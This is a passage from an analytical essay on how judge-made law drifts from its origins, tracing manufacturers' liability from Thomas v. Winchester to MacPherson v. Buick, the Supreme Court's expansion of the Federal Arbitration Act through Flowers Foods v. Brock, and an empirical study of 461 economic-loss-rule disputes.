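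Hunt disagreed, writing that poison, gunpowder, torpedoes, spring guns and loaded rifles are by nature likely to injure people, and that their makers generally intend them to. He compared a wheel to a wagon axle or an ordinary chair, which can hurt somebody if it breaks but is not dangerous in itself. He also read the poison case as depending on the fact that selling poison negligently was a crime, which made it a much narrower precedent than the one Ruggles had written.

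The family's case was weak on its facts. The wheel had run safely for five years, and the buyer testified that he had told Loop about the defects. The court could have rejected the claim for those reasons without discussing chairs.

The next claimant also lost, despite having stronger facts. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), Lott considered a steam boiler that had exploded about three months after a paper company began using it, damaging a neighbour's property. There was evidence that the makers had used poor iron and knew the boiler would stand close to houses and shops. The neighbour also offered to prove that the boiler had killed two people as it went through a house, but the trial judge thought this irrelevant. If the test is whether carelessness puts strangers in imminent danger, a badly made boiler in a village seems to meet it easily.

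Lott never applied that test. He relied on a rule that a builder is liable only to whoever hired him, and dealt with the poison case in one sentence by citing Hunt's opinion. He compared the boiler with Hunt's case, as Hunt had described it, and did not go back to the poison case itself.

Nine years later the court did go back. A painter named Smith had a contract to paint the inside of the dome of the Kings County courthouse, and he hired Stevenson, an experienced scaffold builder, to put up a ninety-foot scaffold. Part of it gave way under one of Smith's workmen, who fell to his death. A witness said Stevenson's men should have lashed the joint with rope, because nails work loose when people walk on the planks.

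Ruggles had explained that a wagon builder was not liable to strangers because his negligence would not naturally and necessarily injure them. In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), Rapallo turned that explanation into a test and found that a scaffold builder's negligence met it, since men would be standing on the scaffold ninety feet up. The case therefore fell within the principle of *Thomas*, and the court ordered a new trial against Stevenson, the builder, with one judge dissenting on that point.

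In an earlier scaffold case, the defendant had put up the scaffold on its own premises. Rapallo said the defendant could be liable even without that fact, so the line of cases no longer depended on it. He also wrote that a maker could be liable where a defect made an article "in itself imminently dangerous". Hunt's test would put a scaffold in the same class as the chair, because nobody builds one to hurt people. Rapallo still did not overrule *Loop*. He said Hunt had decided it on the ground that the wheel was not dangerous and nobody could reasonably have expected the injury.

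### A bottle, an urn and a car

By the early twentieth century the category was taking in household goods. In 1901 a domestic servant in New York City lost an eye when a siphon of aerated water exploded. The bottling company had charged it to 125 pounds per square inch and sold it through a druggist. Bartlett (1908), in *Torgesen v. Schultz*, wrote the opinion that held the company answerable to her, under *Thomas* and similar cases. A year later the same court reached the same result when a large steam-heated coffee urn exploded in a restaurant, in *Statler v. Ray Manufacturing Co.*

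Buick sold a car to a dealer in Schenectady, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel with rotten wooden spokes collapsed, and he was thrown from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable firm that had already supplied it with 80,000 wheels, none of which had turned out to be defective. Buick had not tested the wood, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the fault.

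Cardozo held that a thing is dangerous if its nature makes it reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the maker must make it carefully, whatever the contract says. The danger had to be probable, not just possible, and Cardozo accepted that the relation between maker and victim might sometimes be too remote for liability. He left open whether the firm that made the wheel would also be liable.

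| Decision | What did the damage | Likeness the judges relied on | Duty to strangers? | Where the danger had to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winterbottom* (1842) | Mail coach | None (they rejected the gun) | No | No category yet |
| *Thomas* (1852) | Mislabelled poison | Loaded gun in a child's hands | Yes | In the careless act |
| *Loop* (1870) | Balance wheel | Wagon axle, chair | No | In the purpose and nature of the object |
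| *Losee* (1873) | Boiler | Building work | No | As in *Loop* |
| *Devlin* (1882) | Scaffold | Poison, an earlier scaffold | Yes | In the defect |
| *Torgesen* (1908) | Siphon bottle | Poison | Yes | In the object, or in its ordinary use |
| *Statler* (1909) | Coffee urn | Poison and later cases | Yes | In the object together with the defect |
| *MacPherson* (1916) | Car | Scaffold, railway engine | Yes | In anything likely to injure if badly made |

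Levi's three stages fit this history fairly well. Judges looked for a phrase in the 1840s and 1850s, spent the next half century deciding which objects it covered, and gave up the old category in 1916. But his second stage makes the category sound more settled than it was. The court narrowed it in 1870 and widened it from 1882, and the last column shows that judges changed their minds about what was supposed to be dangerous. A reader of only the decisions up to 1873 would have predicted that the exception for poison would stay very narrow.

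### How Cardozo followed precedent

Cardozo began with *Thomas* but took from it only the idea that a foreseeable danger creates a duty. He treated Ruggles's wagon and horseshoe as mere illustrations, some of which "might be rejected to-day". He was entitled to do this because they were dicta, since Mrs Thomas would have won without them. It was also convenient, because the wagon was the closest thing in the old reports to MacPherson's car.

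Buick argued that the category covered only things whose normal function is to destroy. Cardozo answered that later cases had applied the rule to a scaffold and a coffee urn, which have no such function. He conceded that those cases might have extended the rule, but wrote, "If so, this court is committed to the extension." He also cited decisions by New York's intermediate courts about a building, an elevator and a rope, without saying whether they were right, as evidence of "the trend of judicial thought". *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), an article on those intermediate courts, finds that they both helped and hindered the change.

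Cardozo then addressed the cases against liability. He said the risk in *Loop* could hardly have been imminent if the wheel had lasted five years. He confined *Losee* to its special facts and pointed out that Wright had not manufactured the coach in *Winterbottom*. He said the remaining contrary decisions from other courts differed from his view mainly in how they applied the principle.

Some of Cardozo's summary does not match the opinions. He wrote that the court had decided *Losee* because the risk was too remote, but Lott relied on the builder's rule and said nothing about remoteness. Cardozo also wrote that the court had held the scaffold builder liable, when it had only ordered a new trial, and he called Winterbottom, the coach's driver, a passenger. The mistake about Winterbottom makes no difference, but the one about *Losee* is important. If *Losee* was about remoteness, it becomes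 a case about foreseeable danger in which the maker won, and the line of cases looks much more consistent than it was.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who had written the siphon opinion eight years before, was the only dissenter. He argued that the court could not let MacPherson win without overruling what it had often said about carriages. The car had been going eight miles an hour, and he argued that a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. Cardozo noted that the car was designed to go fifty. Bartlett thought the legislature should change the rule if it was out of date. He also had to explain the scaffold case, and said that Rapallo must have thought scaffolds inherently dangerous.

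Cardozo and Bartlett both quoted the coffee urn opinion. Cardozo chose a sentence about the great danger of an improperly built urn, while Bartlett chose one that began with articles "of an inherently dangerous nature". Judge Hiscock, who had written the opinion, voted with Cardozo. So Hiscock and Bartlett, who had written the two most recent extensions of makers' liability, disagreed about where those extensions led.

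Judging by the opinions, part of the principle already existed. Ruggles had said that a duty could come from danger rather than contract, and Rapallo had applied this to an object that was safe if well made. Cardozo's was the first opinion of the court to apply it to ordinary vehicles, which Ruggles had expressly refused to do.

### What the law drifted from

No statute set out when a maker was liable, so these cases had no anchor text, unlike the decisions on the Federal Arbitration Act. In *Winterbottom*, the obvious substitute, Lord Abinger described the claim as one "of the first impression", meaning that no court had decided one like it, and treated the lack of precedents as a strong reason to reject it. Judges later mistook his court's forecast of a flood of lawsuits for settled law, and it is hard to say that departing from that forecast was unfaithful to anything.

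Ruggles's wagon example is a better point from which to measure drift. He described a case very close to MacPherson's and said that the injured person would lose. Sixty-four years later the same court, relying on his opinion, decided that such a person should win. That is a real change, even if most people would now prefer the second answer.

The middle steps fit the definition of drift better than the last one. From 1882 to 1909 the judges said they were applying *Thomas*, and none of them announced a new rule. Cardozo came closer to announcing one. He wrote that the court had "put aside the notion" that such duties come only from contract, and Bartlett said openly that this amounted to overruling. But Cardozo did not admit that the change was recent and that his own court had made it.

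Path dependence is harder to find. Courts that all knew *Winterbottom* had reached different results by 1916. England's Court of Appeal had reaffirmed it in 1904. A federal appeals court had refused in 1915 to hold Cadillac liable for a defective wheel, on facts very like MacPherson's, while Kentucky's highest court had already decided against Oldsmobile. Yet the federal court reversed itself in 1919, and the House of Lords abandoned the old rule for manufacturers in 1932, in the case where Buckmaster dissented. The order of the cases seems to have affected the timing of each court's change more than the rule it finally adopted. These courts read one another's opinions, though, so their outcomes are not independent.

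### Whether the likenesses did any work

The American law professors Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin think that accounts like Levi's describe a kind of reasoning that does not exist. They argue in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) that seeing a likeness between cases cannot decide anything, because the judge still has to settle which likenesses count. If an earlier court laid down a rule, the judge can apply it. If not, the judge has to use ordinary moral and policy reasoning to work out which result would be best, and the analogy adds nothing to that reasoning.

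The cases give a lot of support to the view that judges choose comparisons to suit their conclusions. Peacock's argument in 1842 already contained most of what Cardozo said in 1916, that the thing is dangerous if badly made and the supplier knows that someone other than the buyer will use it. A coach was no more like a gun in 1916 than in 1842, but judges had changed their view of whether strangers should be able to sue, now that factories sold through dealers and the dealer was the one person sure not to be driving the car. The comparisons in *MacPherson* seem just as optional. A car resembles both a carriage and a railway engine, and each judge chose the one that supported his result.

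*Losee* fits Alexander and Sherwin's theory in a different way. Lott gave no policy reasons and did not weigh similarities between cases. He applied a rule about builders, which is the other method they say judges can use. So even on their theory, policy did not decide all of these cases.

One reply is that analogies help judges notice reasons. Ruggles saw from the facts of the poison case that the immediate buyer may be the person least at risk. Cardozo made the same point about the car dealer, and it is one of his best arguments. Alexander and Sherwin could accept this and still say that the reason decided the case once somebody had noticed it. They would probably be right, but reading old cases is still a good way to find reasons.

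The better reply is that earlier analogies changed what later judges could do without overruling anything. A judge with Cardozo's views sitting in 1874, just after the wheel and boiler cases, would have had to reject two recent decisions of New York's highest court. By 1916 that court had also decided the scaffold, siphon and urn cases, and a judge who wanted to keep the old rule had to account for them. Federal courts did not have to follow those decisions. Judge Sanborn reviewed the whole subject for a federal appeals court in 1903 and kept the old rule, but he conceded that his view could not be reconciled with *Devlin*, the scaffold case.

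Alexander and Sherwin might answer that New York's judges were just more sympathetic to injured strangers, and that *Devlin* resulted from that sympathy. Eight decisions are too few to rule that out. But Bartlett, who was not especially sympathetic, still ruled for the servant who lost her eye, on the authority of a case about mislabelled poison.

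## The Federal Arbitration Act after a century of decisions

The judges who changed manufacturers' liability had no statute to follow. The Federal Arbitration Act is a better test of drift because Congress wrote its main rule in a single sentence in 1925 and has hardly changed the wording since. Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit in which two parties agree, usually in a clause of a larger contract, to have a neutral third person decide their disputes. By agreeing, they give up a jury and most of their right to appeal.

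### What Congress wrote in 1925

American judges used to refuse to order anyone to arbitrate, though they might award damages for breaking an agreement to do so. A House committee traced this refusal to English judges' jealous protection of their own jurisdiction, and said American courts thought the precedent "too strongly fixed to be overturned without legislative enactment". The Supreme Court later quoted the passage in *Southland v. Keating* (1984). The Act therefore began as a legislative fix for lock-in, the kind of fix the justices kept waiting for in the baseball cases.

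In the U.S. Code version of the Act, Section 2 applies to written arbitration clauses in maritime transactions and in any "contract evidencing a transaction involving commerce". It makes them "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would let a court undo any contract, such as fraud. Section 1 defines commerce as commerce among the states or with foreign nations, and exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Sections 3 and 4 require federal courts to pause a lawsuit over a dispute covered by an arbitration agreement, and to order an unwilling party to arbitrate.

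The congressional hearings are the best evidence of what the sponsors intended, and both sides quoted them when the Supreme Court decided *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967). The drafters told Congress that the bill "establishes a procedure in the Federal courts". Charles Bernheimer of the New York Chamber of Commerce agreed that it concerned contracts arising in interstate commerce. Senator Walsh of Montana worried about take-it-or-leave-it contracts, including those for insurance and employment, where "there is nothing for the man to do except to sign it". The bill's supporters assured him that they did not intend it to cover such contracts.

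Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Prima Paint*, took this to mean that Congress wanted to help merchants who shipped goods between states and had disputes in federal court. The majority answered that nothing in the statute limits it to merchants. It would be strange, they wrote, if the Act covered the sale of one can of paint across a state line but not the transfer of a whole paint business. Someone reading the Act directly would therefore give it a wider reach from the text alone than after also reading the hearings.

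### How a federal procedure came to bind state courts

The first big change began with *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a case that did not involve arbitration. The Supreme Court held that federal courts hearing disputes between citizens of different states must follow state law on matters of substance. Congress had assumed in 1925 that federal courts could apply their own general rules in such cases. In 1956 the Court held that sending a dispute to arbitration could affect who wins, which made arbitration look like a matter of substance. If the Act rested only on Congress's power to run the federal courts, federal judges might no longer be able to apply it in ordinary contract cases.

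According to Black, Judge Medina of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in 1959 that the Act rested on Congress's power over interstate commerce and had therefore created a body of national law about arbitration agreements. Medina then used this law to decide what happens when someone says they were tricked into signing the whole contract, which the Act does not mention. He ruled that the arbitration clause was separable from the rest of the contract and still applied despite the accusation, partly because this would further a "liberal policy of promoting arbitration".

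The same question reached the Supreme Court in *Prima Paint*. Prima Paint had bought a paint business from Flood & Conklin and hired the seller as a consultant. A week after signing the consulting agreement, Flood & Conklin filed for bankruptcy, and Prima Paint accused the company of having lied about being solvent. Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the majority, sent the fraud claim to the arbitrators. He relied on section 4, under which a court orders arbitration once it is satisfied that "the making of the agreement for arbitration" is not in issue. It was not in issue here because Prima Paint had challenged the contract as a whole and not the arbitration clause specifically.

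Black replied that the phrase leaves open which accusations put the making of the clause in issue. He seems to be right, since a company that would have rejected the whole contract had it known the truth would have rejected the arbitration clause too. The wording of section 4 allows both results, and the majority chose the one the Second Circuit had already reached. Fortas framed the constitutional question narrowly, as whether Congress could prescribe "how federal courts are to conduct themselves" in matters of interstate commerce, and said it could.

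*Moses H. Cone Memorial Hospital v. Mercury Construction* (1983) was also about federal courts. A federal judge had put a request for arbitration on hold until a parallel state lawsuit finished, and the Supreme Court held that he should not have waited. The Court also described section 2 as declaring a "liberal federal policy favoring arbitration agreements" and said that the law created by the Act applied in state courts too. Later judges quoted both statements constantly, though neither appears in the Act. The first resembled Medina's phrase and an appeals court's 1971 reference to a "liberal national policy favoring arbitration". The second built on *Prima Paint*.

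A year later, *Southland* turned the second statement into a holding. The case included a proposed class action by about 800 California 7-Eleven franchisees against their franchisor. A California statute voided any contract term that waived its protection of franchisees, and the California Supreme Court read this as guaranteeing them a hearing in court. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority held that the federal Act overrode the statute.

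Burger relied heavily on the two earlier cases. He wrote that *Prima Paint* had "clearly implied" that the Act's rules bound state courts, although Fortas had addressed the question only for federal courts. He also quoted a phrase from Fortas's opinion as the holding of *Prima Paint*, but Fortas had been summarising the Second Circuit's view. Fortas had agreed with that court's result "albeit for somewhat different reasons", which he drew from section 4.

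Burger's use of Black's dissent is odder still, because he used part of an argument against the 1967 decision to extend that decision seventeen years later. Black had argued that laws made under the commerce power normally bind state courts, that nobody in the 1920s seemed to expect the Act to bind them, and that the Act was therefore probably not a commerce-power law. Burger accepted the first point, took from *Prima Paint* that the Act was a commerce-power law, and concluded that it bound state courts.

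He did have arguments from the text. If Congress had been regulating only federal courts, he wrote, it had no need to limit the Act to contracts "involving commerce". Section 2 contains no words that confine it to federal courts. He also cited the House committee's statement that the bill would make valid agreements in contracts involving interstate commerce "or which may be the subject of litigation in the Federal courts". The "or" suggests that the contracts involving commerce were not limited to those litigated in federal court. But sections 3 and 4, which cover enforcement, are addressed to federal courts, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that Congress had thought of the whole statute as procedural.

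*Correcting Federalism Mistakes in Statutory Interpretation* (Schwartz 2004) sides with O'Connor and calls the Act before 1984 a "quaint, sixty-year-old procedural statute". Given what the drafters had told Congress, it is hard to imagine the Court reaching Burger's answer in 1930, although the Act's wording alone seems to leave the question fairly open. That answer became natural only after *Erie* had made the procedural reading inconvenient and Medina had found a substitute, so *Southland* depended a good deal on the order of events.

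### Termites, shop workers and telephone customers

After settling which courts the Act bound, the Supreme Court widened the range of disputes it covered. In 1985 the Court allowed arbitration of antitrust claims in a case involving the Japanese car maker Mitsubishi. It found nothing in the Act's text to support a presumption against arbitrating statutory rights. It also saw no reason to depart from "the federal policy favoring arbitration", a policy the Court had announced two years earlier.

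The Supreme Court's *Allied-Bruce Terminix Cos. v. Dobson* (1995) arose from a termite protection plan that Steven Gwin, a homeowner, bought from a local office in Birmingham, Alabama. Alabama's highest court refused to enforce the plan's arbitration clause. Justice Stephen Breyer read the words "involving" and "evidencing" as extending the Act to the limits of Congress's commerce power, rather than restricting it. His argument was mainly about wording, but its effect depended on when he made it, because the Court had greatly enlarged the commerce power between 1925 and 1995. The justices let the statute's coverage grow with the constitutional idea, although they had refused to update an old ruling about commerce in the baseball cases.

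The case had come from a state court, so the Act applied only because of *Southland*. O'Connor continued to think *Southland* was wrong. She wrote that over the past decade the Court had "abandoned all pretense" of finding out what Congress intended, "building instead, case by case, an edifice of its own creation". She still voted with the majority, because she saw no special justification for overruling a precedent on which people had relied, and said Congress should correct the mistake. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented. Scalia said he would not dissent on this point again, but would join any four colleagues who wanted to overrule *Southland*.

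O'Connor's description is close to a definition of drift. Her vote shows how stare decisis can protect drift, because she helped the Court take the next step even though she thought the first was wrong.

In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), a salesman in an electronics shop argued that the exemption for "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce" included him. The Court held, five to four, that it covered only transportation workers. The majority thought the general words should take their meaning from the seamen and railroad employees listed just before them. It also contrasted "engaged in" with "involving", citing *Allied-Bruce* to show that "involving" was wider.

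Each half of this reading has support in the text, but together they produce a result that would probably have surprised Senator Walsh. In 1925 the commerce power covered far fewer workers, so an exemption for those engaged in interstate commerce may have included nearly every employee the Act could have reached. The dissenters made roughly this argument. After *Circuit City*, the Act's coverage had expanded with the commerce power while the exemption had stayed small. Even the *Prima Paint* majority had said in a footnote that section 1 excludes kinds of contract in which one party "characteristically has little bargaining power", which would seem to include a shop assistant's contract.

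In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a telephone that the company had advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and barred customers from bringing claims as a group. California's courts refused to enforce such bans in many consumer contracts, whether or not the contract mentioned arbitration. Under the wording of section 2, that rule looks like a ground for undoing any contract. But five justices held that the Act overrode it, because group proceedings would make arbitration slower and more formal. They relied mainly on the Act's purposes as described in earlier decisions, including a 2010 decision about class arbitration. The ruling was probably based less on the Act's text than any other in the series.

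*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) applied the same approach to employees who wanted to sue together over unpaid overtime. The employees cited a federal labour statute that protects workers' "concerted activities". Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for another majority of five, answered with a textual argument that the statute does not mention arbitration. He relied on *Concepcion* to explain why section 2's exception for ordinary contract defences did not help the employees.

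Garden notes in *Courts may not “make up” new procedural rules to favor arbitration* that the Court repeatedly justified such decisions by saying that arbitration contracts must have "equal footing" with others, and that the results often favoured companies. By 2018 a great many people with take-it-or-leave-it contracts, the people Walsh had worried about, had lost the chance to sue in court or to act as a group, though no single decision had announced this as the new rule.

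### A rule that spread from one court to nine

It is hard to say how much of this history is drift, because able lawyers still disagree about what the Act means. A smaller rule, on waiver, allows a cleaner test. When someone sues despite having agreed to arbitrate, the other side may ask the court to halt the case, but it may lose, or "waive", that right if it litigates for months first. In most areas, federal courts ask only whether a party knowingly gave up its right. For arbitration, most federal appeals courts also required that the delay had harmed the opponent, which lawyers call "prejudice".

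The requirement goes back to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Carcich v. Rederi A/B Nordie* (Kaufman, 1968). Two dockworkers who said they were injured on ships chartered by Cunard sued the shipowners, who brought Cunard into the cases. Cunard's charters provided for arbitration in London. Cunard mentioned this in its early replies but did not formally ask the court to halt the owners' claims until November 1966, more than two years later. The trial judge found that it had waited too long.

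Kaufman reversed him. The shipowners had complained that Cunard was acting inconsistently, and Kaufman answered that what mattered was prejudice, not inconsistency, "for there is an overriding federal policy favoring arbitration". He cited nothing for this policy, and his opinion mentions no section of the Arbitration Act. He did have a precedent from his own court, a 1942 decision that excused a party that first mentioned arbitration ten months into a lawsuit.

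The result was sensible enough on the facts. The dockworkers' claims were going to trial anyway, and the owners could not point to anything they would have done differently had Cunard asked for arbitration sooner. In a footnote, Kaufman limited the ruling by distinguishing older cases in which the party asking for arbitration, unlike Cunard, had started the lawsuit itself, because a party should not "first set in motion judicial proceedings and then arrest them".

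Other courts soon adopted the rule. In 1970 a federal trial court in Louisiana quoted Kaufman's sentence about inconsistency and prejudice and applied his doctrine in *Gulf Central Pipeline Co. v. Motor Vessel Lake Placid*. The Fourth Circuit followed in 1971. The Supreme Court's *Morgan v. Sundance, Inc.* (2022) listed the appeals courts on each side. The table gives the earliest decision *Morgan* cited from each court.

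| Federal appeals court | Earliest decision cited | Must the delay have caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | 1968 | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | 1971 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | 1978 | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit | 1986 | Yes |
| District of Columbia Circuit | 1987 | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | 1990 | Yes |
| Seventh Circuit | 1992 | No |
| Third Circuit | 1995 | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | 2003 | Yes |
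| Eighth Circuit | 2011 | Yes |
| First Circuit | 2014 | Yes |

Nine courts required harm and two did not. The dates are only a rough guide to when each court adopted its position. The Eighth Circuit, for example, was already asking about prejudice in 1991. The nine-to-two count overstates the support for the rule, because the Supreme Court found that the rule and its reasoning had spread from court to court, rather than each court reaching the same view through its own study of the Act. The District of Columbia Circuit, which reached the opposite answer, went back to the Supreme Court's own explanation that the policy was to enforce contracts, not to prefer arbitration.

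As the rule spread, courts also stopped applying Kaufman's limit, as an Eighth Circuit opinion by Loken (2011) shows in *Erdman Company v. Phoenix Land & Acquisition, LLC*. Erdman was building an addition to a surgical centre in Arkansas when the excavation broke into an abandoned mineshaft and a sinkhole opened. Erdman sued the owner for about $2.6 million in unpaid bills, and when the owner made claims of its own, Erdman asked the court to send those to arbitration. Kaufman had set aside this situation, in which the party seeking arbitration had started the lawsuit.

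By then, however, the Eighth Circuit required prejudice even when the party seeking arbitration had sued first. In a footnote, Loken traced the requirement to *Carcich* and noted that Kaufman had distinguished cases like Erdman's. He wrote that the policy favouring arbitration did not require proof of prejudice in such a case. But he also found enough prejudice, so Erdman lost either way and the circuit's general rule survived.

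Loken's discovery did not lead to a correction for eleven years. The Supreme Court had agreed to consider the question in 2011, but both sides dropped the case, much as a settlement later ended the minor-league clubs' challenge to baseball's exemption. The rule's mildness may also have helped it survive. Loken quoted the Seventh Circuit's remark that other courts wanted evidence of prejudice, "but not much".

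Robyn Morgan, an hourly worker at a Taco Bell owned by a company called Sundance, sued over unpaid overtime despite having signed an arbitration agreement. Sundance tried to have the case dismissed, raised fourteen defences without mentioning arbitration, and took part in an unsuccessful mediation. It asked for arbitration nearly eight months after she sued. The trial judge thought the delay had harmed her. The Eighth Circuit disagreed and sent her to arbitration, with one judge dissenting.

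The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the prejudice requirement. Justice Elena Kagan traced the requirement from the Eighth Circuit back to *Carcich* and found that it rested on a misunderstanding of the policy favouring arbitration. She wrote that the policy requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts, and quoted a *Prima Paint* footnote describing Congress's aim as making them as enforceable as other contracts, "but not more so". She also relied on section 6 of the Act, which neither Kaufman nor Loken had mentioned. It requires courts to hear requests for arbitration "in the manner provided by law" for other motions. Since the ordinary law of waiver does not require prejudice, courts applying the Act should not require it either.

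Kagan's account is a little hard on the lower courts. In *Moses H. Cone*, the Supreme Court had told them to resolve doubts in favour of arbitration, including doubts about waiver and delay. Kagan cited the decision for its phrase about policy but did not discuss that instruction. For nearly forty years, a lower court could reasonably have thought that the Supreme Court agreed with Kaufman.

Still, this is a clear example of drift that somebody traced and reversed. The correction was easy because the Supreme Court did not have to overrule any decision of its own, the two dissenting circuits gave it a conflict to resolve, and the line of citations was short enough to follow back to a page with no statutory argument on it. *Southland* is harder to undo in all these respects because it is the Court's own precedent, every state court has to follow it, and decades of later decisions and contracts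 depend on it. Kagan left all of that in place, describing her "sole holding" as a ban on inventing procedural rules to favour arbitration.

### The defence, and the return to section 1

One defense of the larger body of decisions is that much of it follows from the Act's broad words. A contract between a homeowner and a national pest-control business plainly has something to do with interstate commerce, and Congress could have written "merchants" or "federal courts" into section 2 if it had wanted those limits. This argument works well for *Allied-Bruce* but less well for *Concepcion*, where the words seemed to protect the state's rule and the majority relied on the Act's purpose instead.

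They can also point out that Congress has left the decisions standing. As Justice Douglas said about baseball, silence can support either side, but Congress has not been entirely silent here. In 2022 it amended section 2 and added a chapter to the Act to cover sexual assault and sexual harassment claims, without disturbing the rest. That is better evidence of acceptance than inaction, though it may only show which exception could attract enough votes.

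A third defence is that the justices have recently returned to the Act's text. The Supreme Court's *Flowers Foods v. Brock* (2026) reviews three recent decisions that rejected attempts to narrow the exemption for workers. *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019) held that "contracts of employment" include those of independent contractors. *Southwest Airlines v. Saxon* (2022) applied the exemption to an airline worker who loaded cargo but did not cross state lines. *Bissonnette v. LePage Bakeries* (2024) held that a worker can qualify without being employed in the transportation industry.

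The Court decided the fourth case in May 2026. Angelo Brock, who delivered packaged baked goods from a Colorado warehouse to shops around Denver, had sued Flowers Foods over pay. The company wanted arbitration and argued that, to be exempt from the Act, a worker must either cross a state line or handle a vehicle that does. Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, looked up "engage" and "interstate commerce" in dictionaries from around the time of the Act and found no such requirement.

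Gorsuch illustrated the point with three drivers who share one delivery. The first takes the cakes up to the state border, the second carries them ten feet across it, and the third drives them to the customer. On the company's theory, only the second driver takes part in interstate commerce, which he thought could not be right. He also cited an 1871 decision in which the Court said that a steamer carrying goods bound for other states was engaged in interstate commerce, though it never left Michigan.

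This is about as close to direct reading as a court can come, and it shows that judges can return to a statute's words despite long-standing precedent. But Gorsuch stayed within limits that earlier decisions had set. He repeated the holding of *Circuit City* that the exemption covers only transportation workers, which nobody had asked him to reconsider. He also declined to say that section 1 reaches as far as the commerce power did in 1925. So Brock may qualify for the exemption, but the man who sold electronics still would not.

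According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers*, workers in a broader range of transportation jobs may now be able to avoid arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Say Transit Details, Not Labels, Determine Arbitration* (2026) says the policy of enforcing arbitration agreements and the exemption for workers can "sit uneasily together".

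Gorsuch left several questions for later cases, including whether the exemption applies to a contract between two business entities, such as the one between Flowers and a company that Brock owned. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that it does not, while the Second Circuit held in 2025 that it can when one of the entities is a corporation with a single employee. If the Ninth Circuit's view prevails, a firm might be able to take its drivers out of the exemption by contracting only with companies that the drivers own, without changing their work.

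## The economic loss rule: 461 decisions counted

The justices could trace the waiver rule back to a single page of Kaufman's 1968 opinion because the line of citations was short. Most judge-made rules are harder to trace because courts in fifty states work on them at once, partly copying one another. A historian who picks a dozen leading cases can support almost any account of where the law was heading. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tried to avoid this problem by collecting every state appellate decision they could find on one narrow rule and counting what the judges did.

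One of the three, Richard Posner, was a federal appeals judge who had long argued that judge-made law tends toward economically efficient rules. He had also applied a strict version of the economic loss rule as a judge. The results are easier to trust because they went against his theory.

### The rule and a leaking window

The economic loss rule bars people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. Tort is the branch of law that lets people sue over wrongs such as carelessness or fraud, whether or not they had a contract with the wrongdoer. Suppose a builder fits windows carelessly and they let in the rain. The owner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but may have a claim under the building contract. If the rain ruins the owner's furniture, the owner may be able to sue in tort, because the bad work has damaged something other than the work itself.

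Cardozo, who had allowed recovery for physical injury in the Buick case, held fifteen years later in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) that careless accountants owed no duty to a lender who had relied on their audit and lost money. The economic loss rule for defective products dates from a 1965 California case in which bad brakes caused a truck to overturn without hurting the plaintiff or damaging his other property. The court let him recover repair costs and lost profits under his warranty, but not in tort.

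*Torts*, a page on the American Law Institute's ALI Adviser website, ranks the development of the economic loss rule above any other in the past generation of American tort law.

Courts began applying the rule to building disputes in the 1970s, and Niblett and colleagues studied only those disputes. In all but 11, the two sides had a contract or could have made one. Construction changed little over the period and works in much the same way from state to state. This avoids a difficulty with the baseball cases, where the business and the law of commerce both changed while the precedent stood.

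### What they counted

The three researchers searched a legal database for state appeals decided between 1970 and 2005 and discarded most of the 1,171 results. Some of the remaining appeals involved claims against two or three defendants, and the researchers counted the claim against each defendant separately, so the 461 decisions in the sample are, strictly speaking, disputes.

For each dispute, the researchers recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception, and which exception it made. They relied on the judges' reasoning rather than on who won. Parties tend to settle the easy cases, so the share of plaintiffs who win on appeal is a poor measure of what the law is.

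The study sorts the exceptions into two groups. Courts in the vast majority of states accept the "generally recognised" exceptions. The "idiosyncratic" ones have been rejected by other courts: for every decision that allowed such an exception, there was another with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule. The label does not imply that an exception was new or foolish.

| Exception the court applied | Example | Disputes |
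|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised: injury or damage to other property | Rain ruins the furniture | 45 |
| Generally recognised: a separate wrong | A fraud that leads someone to sign the contract | 37 |
| Generally recognised: an accepted independent duty | An architect's duty to the main contractor | 32 |
| Idiosyncratic: a disputed independent duty | A builder's duty to the owner | 39 |
| Idiosyncratic: other reasons | The plaintiff has no contract claim | 18 |

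Courts applied the rule and barred the tort claim in 290 of the 461 disputes. They made an exception in the other 171, or 37 per cent, and 57 of those exceptions were idiosyncratic.

If judges were moving toward the bare rule, all exceptions should become rarer over time. If they were moving toward the rule with its usual exceptions, only the idiosyncratic exceptions should become rarer.

### Down, then up

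Both kinds of exception became rarer at first. The share of disputes in which courts made any exception fell through the 1970s and 1980s, reached its lowest point in the early 1990s and then rose. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10 per cent of disputes in the mid-1990s, then also began to rise.

At least one judge dissented in 11 of the 57 disputes with an idiosyncratic exception (19.29 per cent), against 10 of the 114 with a generally recognised one (8.77 per cent). The courts could be defended on the ground that unusual exceptions came from unusual facts, which a researcher's coding would miss, but the dissents count against this because the dissenting judges knew the facts and still objected. With one dissent fewer in the first group, however, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

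States also differ widely, which the national curve does not show. Colorado's courts have consistently held that a builder owes the owner a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah have rejected it. Virginia imposes no such duty, but neighbouring West Virginia and Maryland do. Among states with many disputes, the share in which courts made exceptions ranged from 16 per cent in New York to 53 per cent in California. California's rate was falling, while the rates in New York, Illinois and Florida were rising.

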